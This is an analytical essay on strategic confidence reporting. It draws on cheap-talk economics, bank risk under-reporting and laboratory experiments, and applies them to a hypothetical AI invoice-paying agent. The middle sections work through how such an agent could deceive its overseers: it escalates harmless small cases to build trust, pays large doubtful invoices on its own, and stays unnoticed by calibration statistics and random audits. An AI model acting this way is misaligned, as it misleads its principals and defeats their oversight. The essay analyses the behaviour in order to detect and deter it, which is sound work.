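An agent can also understate its confidence by reporting "low" on an easy task. This is harder to explain than a low report on a hard task, because it usually gives up a fee that the agent had a good chance of earning without harming its reputation. When the agent expects to fail at a hard task, a low report is truthful, and one attraction of it is that the user doesn't see the agent fail.

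This can benefit the agent only if saying "low" gets the agent treated no worse than saying "high" would. In effect, she has to treat "low" as at least as good a sign of an easy task as "high". Strategic agents can give her reason to do so by reporting their easy tasks as hard and some of their hard tasks as easy. But honest agents report every easy task as "high". To offset this, strategic agents must report "high" more often on hard tasks than on easy ones, by a margin of at least h/(1 − h), where h is again the belief in honesty. That margin can't be more than 1, so h can't be more than one half, whatever the fee or the value of the task.

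Under-reporting therefore occurs in this model only when the user thinks most agents are strategic, and always alongside bluffing. It is more a theoretical possibility than a likely pattern, and the language model in Arghal and colleagues' experiment almost never under-reported.

### What two rounds leave out

The user in the Confidence Game chooses whatever is best for her in the current round, so she never delegates just to find out how good the agent is. A real company might try a new agent on low-stakes tasks first. The user also can't withhold the fee after a failure or promise in advance how she will respond to one.

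Arghal and colleagues argue that the second round can represent all later rounds, because the agent's past affects its future only through its reputation. This is reasonable for a single choice between a fee now and fees later. It is less convincing when the agent makes hundreds of reports, because the user can then check its calibration, and the agent may have time to regain her trust after losing it.

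The proof that honesty is impossible also relies on excluding equilibria whose second round is worse for both sides than another one available to them. If those equilibria are allowed, honest reporting is possible in the first round, but only when the agent is indifferent between the two reports.

Longer relationships can give better results. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020), in *A Reputation for Honesty*, consider a firm that serves an endless series of customers, each of whom buys once. Each period, the firm announces what it will do, such as supply high quality, and then acts. An honest firm always does what it announced, but an opportunistic one may not. Later customers can see whether the firm kept its word.

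If the firm is patient, and customers think there is a small chance that it has no choice of action in a given period, then in every equilibrium it earns nearly as much as if it could commit to the best action each time. Because of that small chance, honest firms make every possible announcement now and then, so no announcement by itself shows that a firm is dishonest. When a firm keeps its word, customers who doubted the announcement get evidence that the firm is honest, so a firm that always keeps its word faces only a limited number of doubters.

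Without that uncertainty, there can be an equilibrium in which the firm earns nothing, however patient it is. Customers take a promise of high quality as a sign of a dishonest firm, so honest firms never make one, and nobody buys.

This result is encouraging for promises, such as "I will send you every invoice over 5,000", because anyone can check whether each one was kept. It applies less well to confidence reports, which can't be checked one at a time.

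### Honest agents that misreport to look honest

In that bad equilibrium, honest firms avoid a true statement because dishonest firms would make it more often. *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) models the same problem in advice-giving. In its example, a social scientist has concluded from the evidence that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. A racist would also oppose the policy, so if she says what she thinks, the policy maker will suspect her of racism and discount her advice on everything else. If she cares enough about those other issues, she recommends the policy against her own judgement, even though she and the policy maker want the same things.

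An invoice agent can be in the same position. Suppose that a payment is either safe or unsafe, with equal probability, and that the agent's own check gives the right answer three-quarters of the time. The principal thinks there is an even chance that the agent shares its goals. Otherwise the agent is biased, wants as much freedom as it can get, and calls every payment safe. Morris's formulas then give the principal's belief that the agent shares its goals, once the truth about the payment is known:

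| What the agent said | What turned out to be true | Belief that the agent shares the principal's goals |
|---|---|---|
| unsafe | either | 100% |
| safe | safe | 43% |
| safe | unsafe | 20% |

The belief started at 50 percent, so the agent loses trust whenever it calls a payment safe, though it loses less if it is right. Morris proves that this holds in every equilibrium in which the advice conveys any information.

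An agent that shares the principal's goals must now weigh the present payment against later ones. If it calls a safe payment unsafe, the principal makes a worse decision today but will listen to the agent tomorrow. With these numbers, and a biased agent that cares equally about both decisions, honest reporting stops being an equilibrium once the later decision matters about twelve times as much as the present one. That ratio is high for two invoices, but less remarkable if the later decision is a large contract or represents a year's work.

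As a result, the agent needlessly escalates payments that it believes are fine. It does this so that the principal will believe it when something more important comes up, not because it fears blame or misjudges its chances.

Making reputation more valuable doesn't solve this, and eventually makes it worse. The more often well-meaning agents say "unsafe" to protect their reputations, the less the principal can infer from it. Each false "unsafe" then does less harm to the current decision, which makes the next one more tempting. "Safe" becomes so suspicious that biased agents stop saying it too. When the future matters enough, nothing the agents say conveys any information. The result is babbling again, even though half the agents want exactly what the principal wants. Morris notes that advice is certain to become worthless only when the present decision is unimportant compared with later ones,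 which limits the harm.

Tracking an agent's reputation can help the principal, because a biased agent may moderate its advice and the principal may find out which agents are biased. But it may also lead a good agent to stop saying what it thinks. Any of these three effects can be the largest. If the present decision matters enough for good agents to stay truthful, the principal is better off tracking reputation.

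Much depends on the direction of the suspected bias. The insiders in Benabou and Laroque's model want the opposite of what their audience wants, rather than the same thing regardless of the facts. A dishonest adviser is then never more likely than an honest one to make a true statement, so honest advisers can tell the truth without looking bad. Morris also considers a principal that fears two opposite biases equally, which for invoices would mean worrying as much about timid agents as about reckless ones. Agents can again report truthfully if they have only two possible reports to choose from. If the scale is finer, reports bunch in the middle because extreme reports in either direction look suspicious.

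Concern for reputation would also support honest reporting if the agent could prove afterwards what its check had shown, because the principal could then punish any false report. Software that keeps a tamper-proof log of its checks comes closer to meeting this condition than a human adviser relying on judgement, although such a log does not record how confident the checks made the software.

### Wanting to look accurate

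Even an agent that nobody suspects of bias may misreport if it wants to look good at its job. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study an expert who has no stake in the decision and cares only about seeming well informed to an evaluator who later sees the facts. They show that such an expert can almost never tell the truth.

In their simplest case, 95 percent of a supplier's invoices are sound, and the agent's check is right 80 percent of the time. When the check flags an invoice, the agent works out that the invoice is still about 83 percent likely to be sound, since most of this supplier's invoices are and the check makes mistakes. If the agent reports a problem, it will probably turn out to be wrong and look incompetent, so it says the invoice is fine. But 83 percent is below the principal's threshold of 90 percent, so the principal would have wanted to review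 the payment.

In this case the agent reports truthfully only if the share of sound invoices is between 20 and 80 percent, the range in which its own check outweighs what everyone already expected. Outside that range it repeats the expected answer. Reports also lean towards the expected answer in the examples with richer information, because an extreme report looks like it came from a bad source. But experts exaggerate if they know how good they are and the evaluator takes their stated beliefs at face value, since better experts tend to hold more extreme beliefs.

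Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Professional Advice* (1999) has the most direct result on confidence reports. In its model, the expert can choose from an unlimited range of messages, but the most informative equilibrium uses at most two. These messages convey the direction of the expert's information but not its strength. An agent that cares only about looking competent might therefore credibly tell its principal that an invoice looks better or worse than usual, but not whether its chance of success is 0.85 or 0.95, and the decision to review it depends on that difference.

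## Why would an agent escalate harmless cases and act alone on consequential ones?

An agent that wants to keep its principal's trust can be scrupulous about the many cases that matter little to it and risk its reputation only on the few that matter a lot. This option doesn't exist in models such as the Confidence Game, where every task is equally important.

### The stakes cutoff

Suppose the invoice agent wants a favoured supplier to get its money without questions, and wants this more the larger the invoice is. It now has a doubtful invoice with stakes s. If it pays without escalating, it gains g × s, where g measures how much it cares. With probability d, the principal later discovers that the agent knew about the doubt, and supervises it more closely for a while. The agent values the freedom it loses at V. It therefore acts alone only if g × s is more than d × V, which means only if

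s > dV/g

With d = 0.5, V = 20 and g = 1, the cutoff is 10. If the agent paid a doubtful invoice with stakes of 1, it would gain 1 and lose an average of 10, so it escalates. If the stakes are 50, it would still lose an average of 10 but gain 50, so it pays.

The agent does this because its gain grows with the stakes but its loss of trust doesn't, since a principal can't withdraw more trust than it has given. Even if discovery were certain, this agent would act alone whenever the stakes were above 20. If the loss of trust grew in proportion to the stakes, s would cancel out of the comparison, and the agent would act alone on every doubtful invoice or on none. A clerk who skips reviews only to save time gains about as much from skipping a small one as a large one, and so has no reason to single out the large ones.

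V may also be smaller than it looks. A principal with no other expert to turn to is worse off when it stops listening, so it may forgive the agent instead. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) examines repeated advice in which the two sides can renegotiate after a breach, so a threat works only if they wouldn't both prefer to drop it. The receiver's payoff is then always lower than the best it could achieve without renegotiation. If the prospect of forgiveness cut V from 20 to 5, the invoice agent's cutoff would fall from 10 to 2.5.

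### A thousand invoices

Let one unit of stakes be 100, the cost of a wrong payment in the original example. A wrong payment on an invoice with stakes of 50 then costs the company 5,000, while a review still costs 10. Over a year, the agent handles these invoices:

| Invoices | Number | Stakes of each | Chance of success | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 1 | 95% | pays |
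| Doubtful and small | 95 | 1 | 70% | escalates |
| Doubtful and large | 5 | 50 | 70% | pays |

The agent escalates 95 percent of the doubtful invoices, but the escalated ones account for only 27.5 percent of the doubtful invoices' total stakes (95 of 345).

The company's expected costs for the year show how much the other five matter:

| Arrangement | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| The agent escalates every doubtful invoice | 5,500 |
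| The company reviews all 1,000 invoices | 10,000 |
| The agent escalates only the small doubtful ones | 12,950 |
| The agent escalates nothing | 14,850 |

The selective agent delivers about a fifth of the savings that honest escalation would have produced. The company would be better off reviewing everything.

The company would get no warning from its usual statistics. The agent's estimates for the invoices it escalates are accurate, as before. Suppose the company treats every payment the agent makes alone as a claim of 95 percent confidence. On average, 94.9 percent of the 905 payments succeed. That is about one more failure than the claims imply, and chance alone often changes the number of failures by six or seven. Calibration counts each invoice equally, whatever its size, so five large ones hardly affect it.

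Harmless escalations can also earn trust. If the principal assumes that dishonest agents always claim confidence, a single admission of doubt convinces it that the agent is honest. A principal that has considered selective escalation would learn nothing from the same admission, since honest and selective agents both escalate small doubtful invoices. The selective agent would still have to admit its doubt, because hiding it would count against the agent if the principal found out.

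The trust an agent gains by escalating harmless cases may lower the cutoff. If a reassured principal checks less, and d falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the agent starts acting alone at stakes of 4 instead of 10. However, a trusted agent has more freedom to lose, so V may also rise.

### Cashing in a reputation

The idea of an enemy that behaves well until it can gain from betrayal is older than these examples. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust another party whose motives are uncertain. The other party can show it is reliable only through its actions, and it becomes credible by consistently supplying accurate and valuable information. Even an enemy therefore has a reason to be helpful for a time, and Sobel describes when it benefits from exploiting the trust it has built.

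In the invoice example, each of the 95 small escalations saves the company 20 after the cost of review, while escalating a large invoice would have saved 1,490. A principal that credited escalations by value would be much less impressed by the agent's record than one that counted them.

Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, give a numerical example of a similar pattern. A board fills a post for five terms, choosing each time between two candidates. The safe candidate is certain to be worth 0.5 per term. The risky one is worth 1 in a term when he follows the board's preferred policy and 0 when he follows the opposite one, and the chance that he shares the board's aims is only one in three. For a single term, the board would choose the safe candidate. Over five terms, it hires the risky one for at least the first four. If he is secretly an opponent, he follows the board's policy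 for three terms, has an even chance of following it in the fourth, and does what he wants in the fifth. The board still benefits from his pretence, with an expected total of about 4.2, compared with 2.5 from the safe candidate.

All five terms are equally important there, so the opponent only has to consider how much time is left. Unequal stakes change his timing. With the same payoffs, if the second term mattered more than four times as much as each of the others, an opponent with a clean record would stop pretending in that term, because nothing he could later earn from his reputation would make up for the missed opportunity.

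Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, had already asked when a government should use a double agent or a cracked code, given that using it risks revealing it. In his model, the best rule is to save the resource until the stakes reach a cutoff, but waiting for the perfect occasion is a mistake. He illustrates this with a die game in which waiting costs money. A player who accepts any roll of three or more makes 8.25 dollars on average, compared with 7 dollars for accepting the first roll and a loss of 3 dollars for insisting on a six. Axelrod also concludes that leaders may be most overconfident in their predictions of an opponent just when the stakes become large. A principal that judges its agent by 995 small invoices risks the same overconfidence when the stakes rise.

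In Sobel's account and its successors, an agent usually builds trust first and exploits it later, which destroys the trust (Bils, Judd and Smith, 2024). The invoice agent can build trust and exploit it in the same week, because the principal doesn't always discover the exploitation and, when it does, supervises the agent more closely only for a while.

Importance has the opposite effect on an honest adviser who fears looking biased. Morris (1997) extends Sobel's framework by giving each decision a random importance, so a well-meaning agent may needlessly escalate trivial invoices and be frank about large ones. A long list of trivial escalations could therefore come from either an honest agent or a biased one.

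### Does it help to start small?

A natural precaution is to give a new agent unimportant cases first and raise the stakes as it proves itself. The selective agent would pass such a trial, however long, if every case was below its cutoff.

*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) gives a different reason for beginning with low stakes. In one of its examples, a manufacturer knows more about demand than a retailer does and recommends a retail price. The retailer sets the actual price and may secretly want a different one than the manufacturer does. In the model, the right decision is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An unbiased retailer wants to match it, and a biased one wants to exceed it by b. Each side's loss is the squared difference between the actual decision and the one it wanted, multiplied by the stakes of that decision. The manufacturer sees each decision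 after the retailer makes it.

A biased retailer that follows good advice gives up b² times the present stakes. If it does what it wants instead, the manufacturer stops giving it useful information, so it has to guess and loses a quarter of the later stakes. With two decisions, the retailer is willing to follow the advice on the first only if the second is at least 4b² times as important. In longer relationships, the same ratio holds from each decision to the next. With b = 1, each decision carries four times the stakes of the one before. If b is below 0.5, the ratio is below 1, so the stakes shrink over time.

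The arrangement doesn't weed out biased retailers early. Atakan and colleagues plot a case with ten decisions, b = 1 and a 90 percent chance that the retailer is biased. The retailer follows the advice for the first six decisions whether or not it is biased. The chance of betrayal is then 20 percent at the seventh decision and 50 percent at each later one that the relationship reaches. The last decision carries three-quarters of the total stakes, and a retailer that reaches it without a betrayal still has a 50 percent chance of being biased.

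The manufacturer accepts this because exposing the retailer would end their communication, and it would rather inform even a biased retailer than leave it uninformed. With two decisions, b = 1 and a 60 percent chance that the retailer is biased, the manufacturer's expected loss is 0.56 if the stakes rise in this way, but 0.75 if it learns at the start whether the retailer is biased.

This reasoning carries over only partly to the invoice agent. Both the agent and the retailer weigh what they can take now against the value of later trust, so the promise of larger cases restrains them both. But the retailer receives the information, whereas the invoice agent holds it. Early exposure of a bad agent is also useful to the company, which can then review every invoice for 10 each. The manufacturer also always sees the retailer's betrayals. If it noticed only half of them, the second of two decisions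 would have to be eight times as important as the first, instead of four times, to deter a retailer with b = 1.

The speed of promotion therefore matters more to the company than a low starting point. Suppose the agent has a 0.5 probability of being discovered if it acts alone now, and discovery would remove its one remaining chance to act alone on a larger case. Ignoring any other future work, the agent waits if the later case is more than twice as large as the present one. If the company raises the case size from 10 to 50, the agent waits and first acts alone at 50. If the company raises it only to 15, the agent acts at 10, where it does less harm.

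Other evidence does favour starting small. Atakan and colleagues cite experiments by Andreoni and co-authors in which subjects playing a game of cooperation and betrayal chose to begin with low stakes when they could set them. Atakan and colleagues leave open whether important decisions should come first when good advisers have a reason to distort their advice, as in Morris's model.

Axelrod mentions another possibility in a note on treaties. Staged withdrawals and some arms-control agreements keep the stakes of each stage roughly equal, so that neither side ever gains by breaking the agreement. If the company could split a payment with stakes of 50 into fifty instalments and treated each as a separate case, every case would be below the agent's cutoff.

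### What the agent has to get right

Selective escalation requires the agent to recognise which cases are important, though a rough sense may be enough. Suppose it correctly flags four of the five large doubtful invoices but also flags one in twenty of the small ones. Flagged invoices then have average stakes of about 23, well above the cutoff of 10, while unflagged ones average about 1.5. The agent does best to act alone on everything it flags and escalate the rest, and the company would still lose most of the benefit of review.

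The agent's own gain also matters, and it may not match the principal's stakes. An agent that favours one supplier might withhold that supplier's small invoices from review and escalate another's large ones. It would then be escalating selectively, but the damage would not be concentrated in the largest cases.

The agent also has to judge whether a better opportunity is coming. So far, each discovery has reduced its payoff by a fixed 20. Suppose instead that one discovery permanently ends its freedom, and that its ordinary future work is worth 20. At the last of the five large invoices, the cutoff is still 10. With one more large invoice to come, trust is worth 60, because it also gives the agent a chance to gain 50 on that invoice, and the cutoff rises to 30. With four more to come, the cutoff is 47.5. The agent still acts alone on an invoice of 50, which is only slightly above the cutoff,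 and on average the company catches it after about two of the five.

If the agent expected a single invoice with stakes of 200 later, it would escalate all five. Its record on large invoices would then be spotless, but no one could tell from that record what it meant to do with the largest. Axelrod proves that a simple cutoff is the best rule in his basic model but notes that it need not be in a broader class of models.

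Axelrod observes that the owner of a secret resource has more reason to use it on a lesser occasion if the resource is at constant risk each year and important events are rare. Waiting is likewise less attractive to an agent that the company might replace at any time.

Finally, the agent has to apply its rule consistently. Acting alone on the five large invoices is worth 200 to it, after expected losses of trust. If it made the wrong choice on one doubtful invoice in ten, it would act alone on nine or ten small ones, gaining 1 and losing an expected 10 on each. It would also sometimes escalate a large one. Its net gain would fall to about 95. The scheme might still be worthwhile for the agent, but the company would have many more chances to notice it.

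### Telling selective escalation from honest error

The most informative comparison is between equally doubtful cases with different stakes. An honest agent that understands the costs should escalate more readily as the stakes rise. For an invoice with stakes of 50, a review is worthwhile unless the chance of success is above 99.8 percent. A selective agent escalates less readily as the stakes rise.

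If the agent had overlooked five of the 100 doubtful invoices at random, the chance that they would be exactly the five large ones would be about one in 75 million. But the company can notice this pattern only if it examines payments that the agent never escalated, and a small random check of those 905 would probably miss all five. It can check the large invoices first, since the amounts are written on them. In other kinds of work, the principal may find it as hard to tell which cases have high stakes as to tell which ones the agent doubts.

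Payment results are a poor substitute. Even if each large invoice has only a 70 percent chance of success, there is a 53 percent chance that at most one of the five fails. Noise of this kind also protects the insiders in Benabou and Laroque's model.

Even if the agent escalates much less often when the stakes are high, that wouldn't prove a motive. Large invoices are rare, so an honest agent may have had little practice judging them and may be overconfident about them. The company could test this by changing the agent's incentives without changing the difficulty of the task, for example by hiding the supplier's name on the same large invoices. An agent that misjudges large invoices should continue to do so, but one that was protecting a supplier would no longer know which invoices to protect, so it should now escalate most of the large ones it had handled alone. The test would mislead if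 the name also helped an honest agent judge risk, or if the agent recognised the supplier from other details.

The company could also raise the chance of discovery and announce it. If d rose from 0.5 to 1, the selective agent's cutoff would move from 10 to 20, and the agent would start sending doubtful invoices in that range for review. An honest agent might also take more care after the announcement, but it would have no reason to change its behaviour only in that range. The selective agent would still not send the five invoices with stakes of 50 for review.

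## Do people and firms understate risk when the report decides how closely they are watched?

Since the late 1990s, large banks have been in much the same position as the invoice agent. They estimate the risk of their own trading, and a higher estimate costs them money because they have to hold more capital. Supervisors can't easily check an estimate when the bank makes it, but later losses help to show whether it was too low. Banks that are short of capital seem to report too little risk, although much of the evidence comes from the financial crisis of 2007–2009. In laboratory games, people with a reason to mislead usually reveal more information than the theory of cheap talk predicts.

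### What a bank reports

A bank's value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss it expects its trading positions to exceed on only one day in a hundred. A bank that reports a VaR of $50 million is in effect 99 percent confident that it won't lose more than that tomorrow.

Under the rules in force during the main study below, a bank converted its one-day VaR to a ten-day figure, usually by multiplying it by the square root of 10, and had to hold at least three times that amount in capital. A bank reporting a VaR of $50 million therefore needed at least $474 million. If it reported $40 million instead, it needed $95 million less. These sums matter even to very large banks. In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) put the average charge for the banks they studied at $1.67 billion in 2008, about half of a typical bank's dividends that year.

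Banks have a lot of discretion in estimating VaR, so supervisors compare the estimates with later results, a procedure known as backtesting. They count the exceptions, meaning the days in the past year (about 250 trading days) on which the bank lost more than its VaR. An accurate estimate should produce 2.5 exceptions a year on average. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sorts banks into three zones by this count and raises the multiplier for those with too many:

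| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance if VaR is accurate | Chance if VaR is 12% too low | Chance if VaR is 19% too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3 | 89% | 44% | 13% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 3.40 to 3.85 | 11% | 53% | 65% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | under 0.1% | 3% | 22% |

The last three columns follow from the Committee's probabilities, assuming that trading results are normally distributed and each day is independent. Any cutoff that caught most of the understating banks would also catch many honest ones, so the Committee chose three zones instead of a single pass mark.

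The higher multiplier does little more than cancel out the understatement. The Committee set the increases to bring a faulty model back up to the 99 percent standard, not to recover what the bank had already saved. On the table's assumptions, a bank that always reported accurately would hold capital averaging about 3.05 times its true ten-day VaR, since bad luck would sometimes put it in the yellow zone. A bank that always understated its VaR by 19 percent would average about 2.94 times.

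Scrutiny is probably the stronger deterrent. A bank in the yellow zone has to show that its model is sound, and supervisors can stop a bank from using a seriously flawed one. But the penalty comes later than the saving, and a bank that needs capital today may find it easier to raise by the time the exceptions have accumulated.

### Banks with little capital

Begley and colleagues collected VaR figures and exceptions from the financial reports of 16 commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. Their main sample has 497 bank-quarters (one bank in one quarter) from 2002 to 2013.

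The banks overstated their risk in calm years, perhaps to stay safely in the green zone, and understated it in the crisis, when accuracy mattered most. They averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009, and 0.15 in 2010–2013. The reports look well calibrated overall because these errors offset each other. The average for the whole period was 0.54, and accurate reports would have produced about 0.63.

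A surge of exceptions in a crisis doesn't show deliberate misreporting, because markets moved more than past data had suggested. Begley and colleagues therefore asked whether exceptions rose most at the banks with the strongest reason to understate risk. Banks with little equity, or shareholders' capital, have the most to gain from a lower capital requirement. They compared each bank with its own average, to remove lasting differences in skill, and with other banks in the same quarter, to remove shared shocks. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter. They estimate that this corresponds to understating VaR by about 20 percent.

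A bank that takes more risk when it is short of capital should report a higher VaR, but its losses should still exceed that VaR on only one day in a hundred. Extra risk-taking alone therefore can't explain the extra exceptions.

The relationship was also stronger where banks had more to gain from understating risk. It was nearly twice as strong at banks whose share price had fallen by at least 5 percent in the previous quarter, which would have made selling new shares especially unattractive, and it came mostly from banks with large trading operations. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same fall in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions, compared with about one more in other quarters. Begley and colleagues conclude that the reports became least informative when they mattered most.

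### Bad incentives or bad models?

Much of this may have an innocent explanation. The banks least prepared for the crisis may have both lost capital and had poor risk models. Their exceptions would then have risen as their equity fell, even if they were reporting honest estimates.

The boundary between the green and yellow zones offers a way to separate the two explanations. A bank's zone depends on a full year of results, so at the start of a quarter the bank already knows its exceptions from the previous three. With three or fewer, it can expect to finish the year in the green zone if it reports carefully. With four, one more exception will put it in the yellow zone, so it has less reason to be careful. A bank with four exceptions is unlikely to have a much worse model than a bank with three, but it has quite different incentives.

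Among banks with two to seven recent exceptions, those below the boundary averaged 0.50 exceptions in the next quarter, while those above it averaged 2.48. After adjusting for equity and for differences between banks and quarters, banks above the boundary still had about 1.2 more exceptions. Begley and colleagues found no notable difference when they repeated the analysis with artificial boundaries elsewhere on the scale.

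The design is clever, but only 24 of the 445 observations in these tests were in the yellow group. Banks with six or seven recent exceptions probably have worse models than banks with two or three, and a bad model keeps producing exceptions until someone fixes it. Begley and colleagues tried to allow for this by controlling for the previous quarter's exceptions, and in separate tests they left out 2007 and the Lehman quarter. The link between low equity and exceptions remained each time. But when they left out the whole crisis, from mid-2007 to the end of 2009, and kept the comparisons within banks and quarters, the link was no longer distinguishable from zero. This could mean that banks understate risk mainly when capital is scarce, or that the least prepared banks accounted for the result.

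### Different reports on the same loan

*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) avoids part of this problem by comparing what several banks reported about the same borrower at the same time. It uses syndicated loans, in which several banks each lend part of the money. Each bank reports its own estimate of the chance that the borrower will default, and a lower estimate reduces the capital the bank has to hold. Banks with less capital reported lower chances of default.

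The gap could be large. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014), an earlier version of the study, covers 15 banks and nearly 15,000 loans. It finds that risk estimates differ by up to one percentage point between banks with low and high capital, while the median estimate was only 0.7 percent. For a typical loan, a difference that large could change the required capital by about a third. The data run from 2010 to 2013, so the financial crisis can't account for the pattern.

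Plosser and Santos give two reasons to doubt that banks with little capital are simply more optimistic, and hold less capital because they see less danger. First, the pattern also appears within individual banks over time, which rules out a fixed difference in attitude. Second, the default estimates of low-capital banks do less to explain the interest rates on loans that those banks arranged, and there would be no obvious reason for this if the estimates were sincere. The banks seem to have known things about borrowers that they used to set prices but left out of their reports to supervisors.

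Disagreement between two banks doesn't show which one is wrong. Plosser and Santos cite evidence from Behn, Haselmann and Vig that banks in Germany reported lower chances of default on loans whose capital charge depended on the bank's own model than on loans with a standard charge. But the loans with the lower estimates defaulted more often.

### Understating risk without a false statement

Banks don't have to invent numbers to report less risk. They can choose among permitted methods, some of which produce lower figures. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, studied three such choices at 17 large banks between 2002 and 2019:

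- A bank can replay past market movements or have a computer generate many random scenarios, a method known as Monte Carlo simulation. Banks that used Monte Carlo reported about 10 percent more risk.
- It can calculate a ten-day VaR directly or scale up a one-day figure. Scaling up went with about 13 percent more reported risk.
- It can use the required minimum of one year of past data or a longer period. A longer period went with about 50 percent more.

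Banks with low equity were about 30 percent less likely to make the more conservative choices. They could usually avoid those choices without being penalised, because a bank leaves the green zone only if it has at least five exceptions in a year, and the average in this sample was about 1.4. *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026), a later version of the study, found that banks with a softer simulation method had higher actual market risk but reported less of it.

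The 50 percent figure may be unreliable. Only one bank in the sample changed the length of its data period, so the figure comes almost entirely from comparing different banks, which may differ in other ways. Banks with longer data periods also had more exceptions, mostly because of the crisis, when older data made markets look calmer than they were. The 10 percent figure for Monte Carlo is only weakly significant.

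An organisation can understate its risk through its choice of method, without anyone in it lying. Each method is defensible, but choosing the lenient one when capital is short biases the result. Similarly, if a developer tested several ways for a software agent to estimate its chance of success and kept the one that led to the fewest interruptions, the agent would probably end up overconfident even though nobody meant it to be.

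Supervisors had more success when banks needed their approval to change a model. Mariathasan and colleagues found 252 such changes. Low-equity banks were less likely than others to get tighter models approved, but no more likely to get looser ones approved. If low-equity banks asked for looser models more often, as their incentives suggest, supervisors must have rejected some of those requests.

### How far the comparison with banks goes

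A bank's trading losses appear in its accounts whether or not a supervisor looks for them. But an AI agent that wrongly pays an invoice may leave no sign of the mistake until someone examines the payment, so its principal could have a much less complete record of errors than a bank supervisor has of losses.

The supervisor's task is also simpler because VaR always refers to the same 99 percent, so every trading day tests the same claim. An agent might be 70 percent confident about one task and 95 percent about the next, so its principal would need many cases at each level to check them all. The zones show that even with 250 tests of a single claim each year, a supervisor often can't distinguish a moderate understatement of risk from bad luck.

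A principal could adapt the loan study's approach by asking several agents about the same task. Comparing their answers would reveal less if the agents were copies of one system, since they would tend to share its errors and incentives. Banks have a milder version of this problem. Mariathasan and colleagues report that banks' methods have become more alike, which leaves the financial system more exposed to whatever those methods miss.

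### Cheap talk in the laboratory

Researchers in the bank studies have to infer what a bank really believed, but in an experiment they know what a participant believes because they supply the information themselves. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, had students play a simple version of the game that Crawford and Sobel analysed.

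In each round, a computer drew one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it only to the sender. The sender sent a message about the number, and the receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned the most, 110 points, by matching the number. The sender wanted the action to be higher than the number by d, which both players knew. The same two students never played together twice, so neither had a reputation to protect.

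The table compares the results with the most informative equilibrium. A correlation of 1 means the message tracked the number perfectly, and 0 means it carried no information.

| Gap between the players' goals (d) | Correlation of message and number: predicted | Actual | Receiver's average points: predicted | Actual | Sender's average points: predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 110.0 | 101.8 | 106.2 | 99.1 |
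| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 95.4 | 93.5 | 89.5 | 88.8 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 87.4 | 83.7 | 72.4 | 75.0 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 71.6 | 65.8 | 29.5 | 36.9 |

Messages became less informative as the players' goals moved apart, as the theory predicts. But they were more informative than the theory allows in every case except the one where it predicts complete honesty. Economists call this overcommunication.

Even where the only equilibrium was babbling (d = 4), messages carried some information about the number, often because senders exaggerated predictably. When the message was 5, the true number averaged 3.25, and 44 percent of the time it was 1. A receiver who knew this could have corrected for the exaggeration.

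Many of the students acting as receivers didn't discount the senders' exaggeration enough. With d = 4, receivers would have averaged about 72 points by ignoring every message and always choosing 5, but they trusted the messages too much and earned 66, which benefited the senders. *A Laboratory Test of the No-Policy-Bias Implication of the Crawford-Sobel Game* reanalyses the experiment and finds that the receivers' average choice was biased in every version. The result that a biased agent gains nothing on average by exaggerating therefore holds only if the principal discounts the exaggeration correctly.

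According to *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, 25 years of experimental evidence supports the prediction that people share less information as their interests diverge, but gives little or no support to the prediction that they report a range containing the true number. Senders tend instead to report a number higher than the true one.

### Why people reveal so much

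One possible reason is that people dislike lying. Another is that they misjudge what the other player will do. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, tested both with 240 students in Hong Kong.

In their main game, the sender sees a colour, blue or green. If it is blue, one action gives both players 80 points. If it is green, the receiver's best action gives the receiver 80 but the sender only 10. The receiver can also play safe, which gives both players 50 whatever the colour. The only equilibrium is babbling, so the receiver should always play safe.

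Receivers averaged 57.6 points in practice, so they were learning something. Senders who saw green admitted it only 4 percent of the time. They claimed blue 43 percent of the time and said "either blue or green" 53 percent of the time. This evasive message is true, and it is the best choice for a selfish sender who expects the receiver to take it at face value and play safe. But senders rarely used it when the colour was blue, so 92 percent of the evasive messages came from senders who had seen green, and an alert receiver could work this out.

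In the main version of the experiment, each side was a pair of students who exchanged written suggestions before choosing, so the researchers could see what the players believed about their opponents. Most of the truthful messages were the senders' best responses to those beliefs, even though the beliefs were often wrong. Students who reported honestly in a separate dice task, where lying earned more money and no other player was involved, were not reliably more honest in the games against other players. Lafky and colleagues conclude that strategic thinking explains overcommunication better than a preference for telling the truth does.

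If they are right, a principal shouldn't expect the same openness from an agent that predicts its reactions more accurately. Some evidence from people supports this. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, had Taiwanese students play a similar game with five possible numbers and a simpler one with three. Both games produced overcommunication, but results in the simpler one were closer to equilibrium, presumably because it was easier to think through. Practice has a less consistent effect. Cai and Wang found no clear sign of learning in up to 31 rounds, whereas Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, had two senders compete to influence one receiver and found that exaggeration grew over time until communication broke down.

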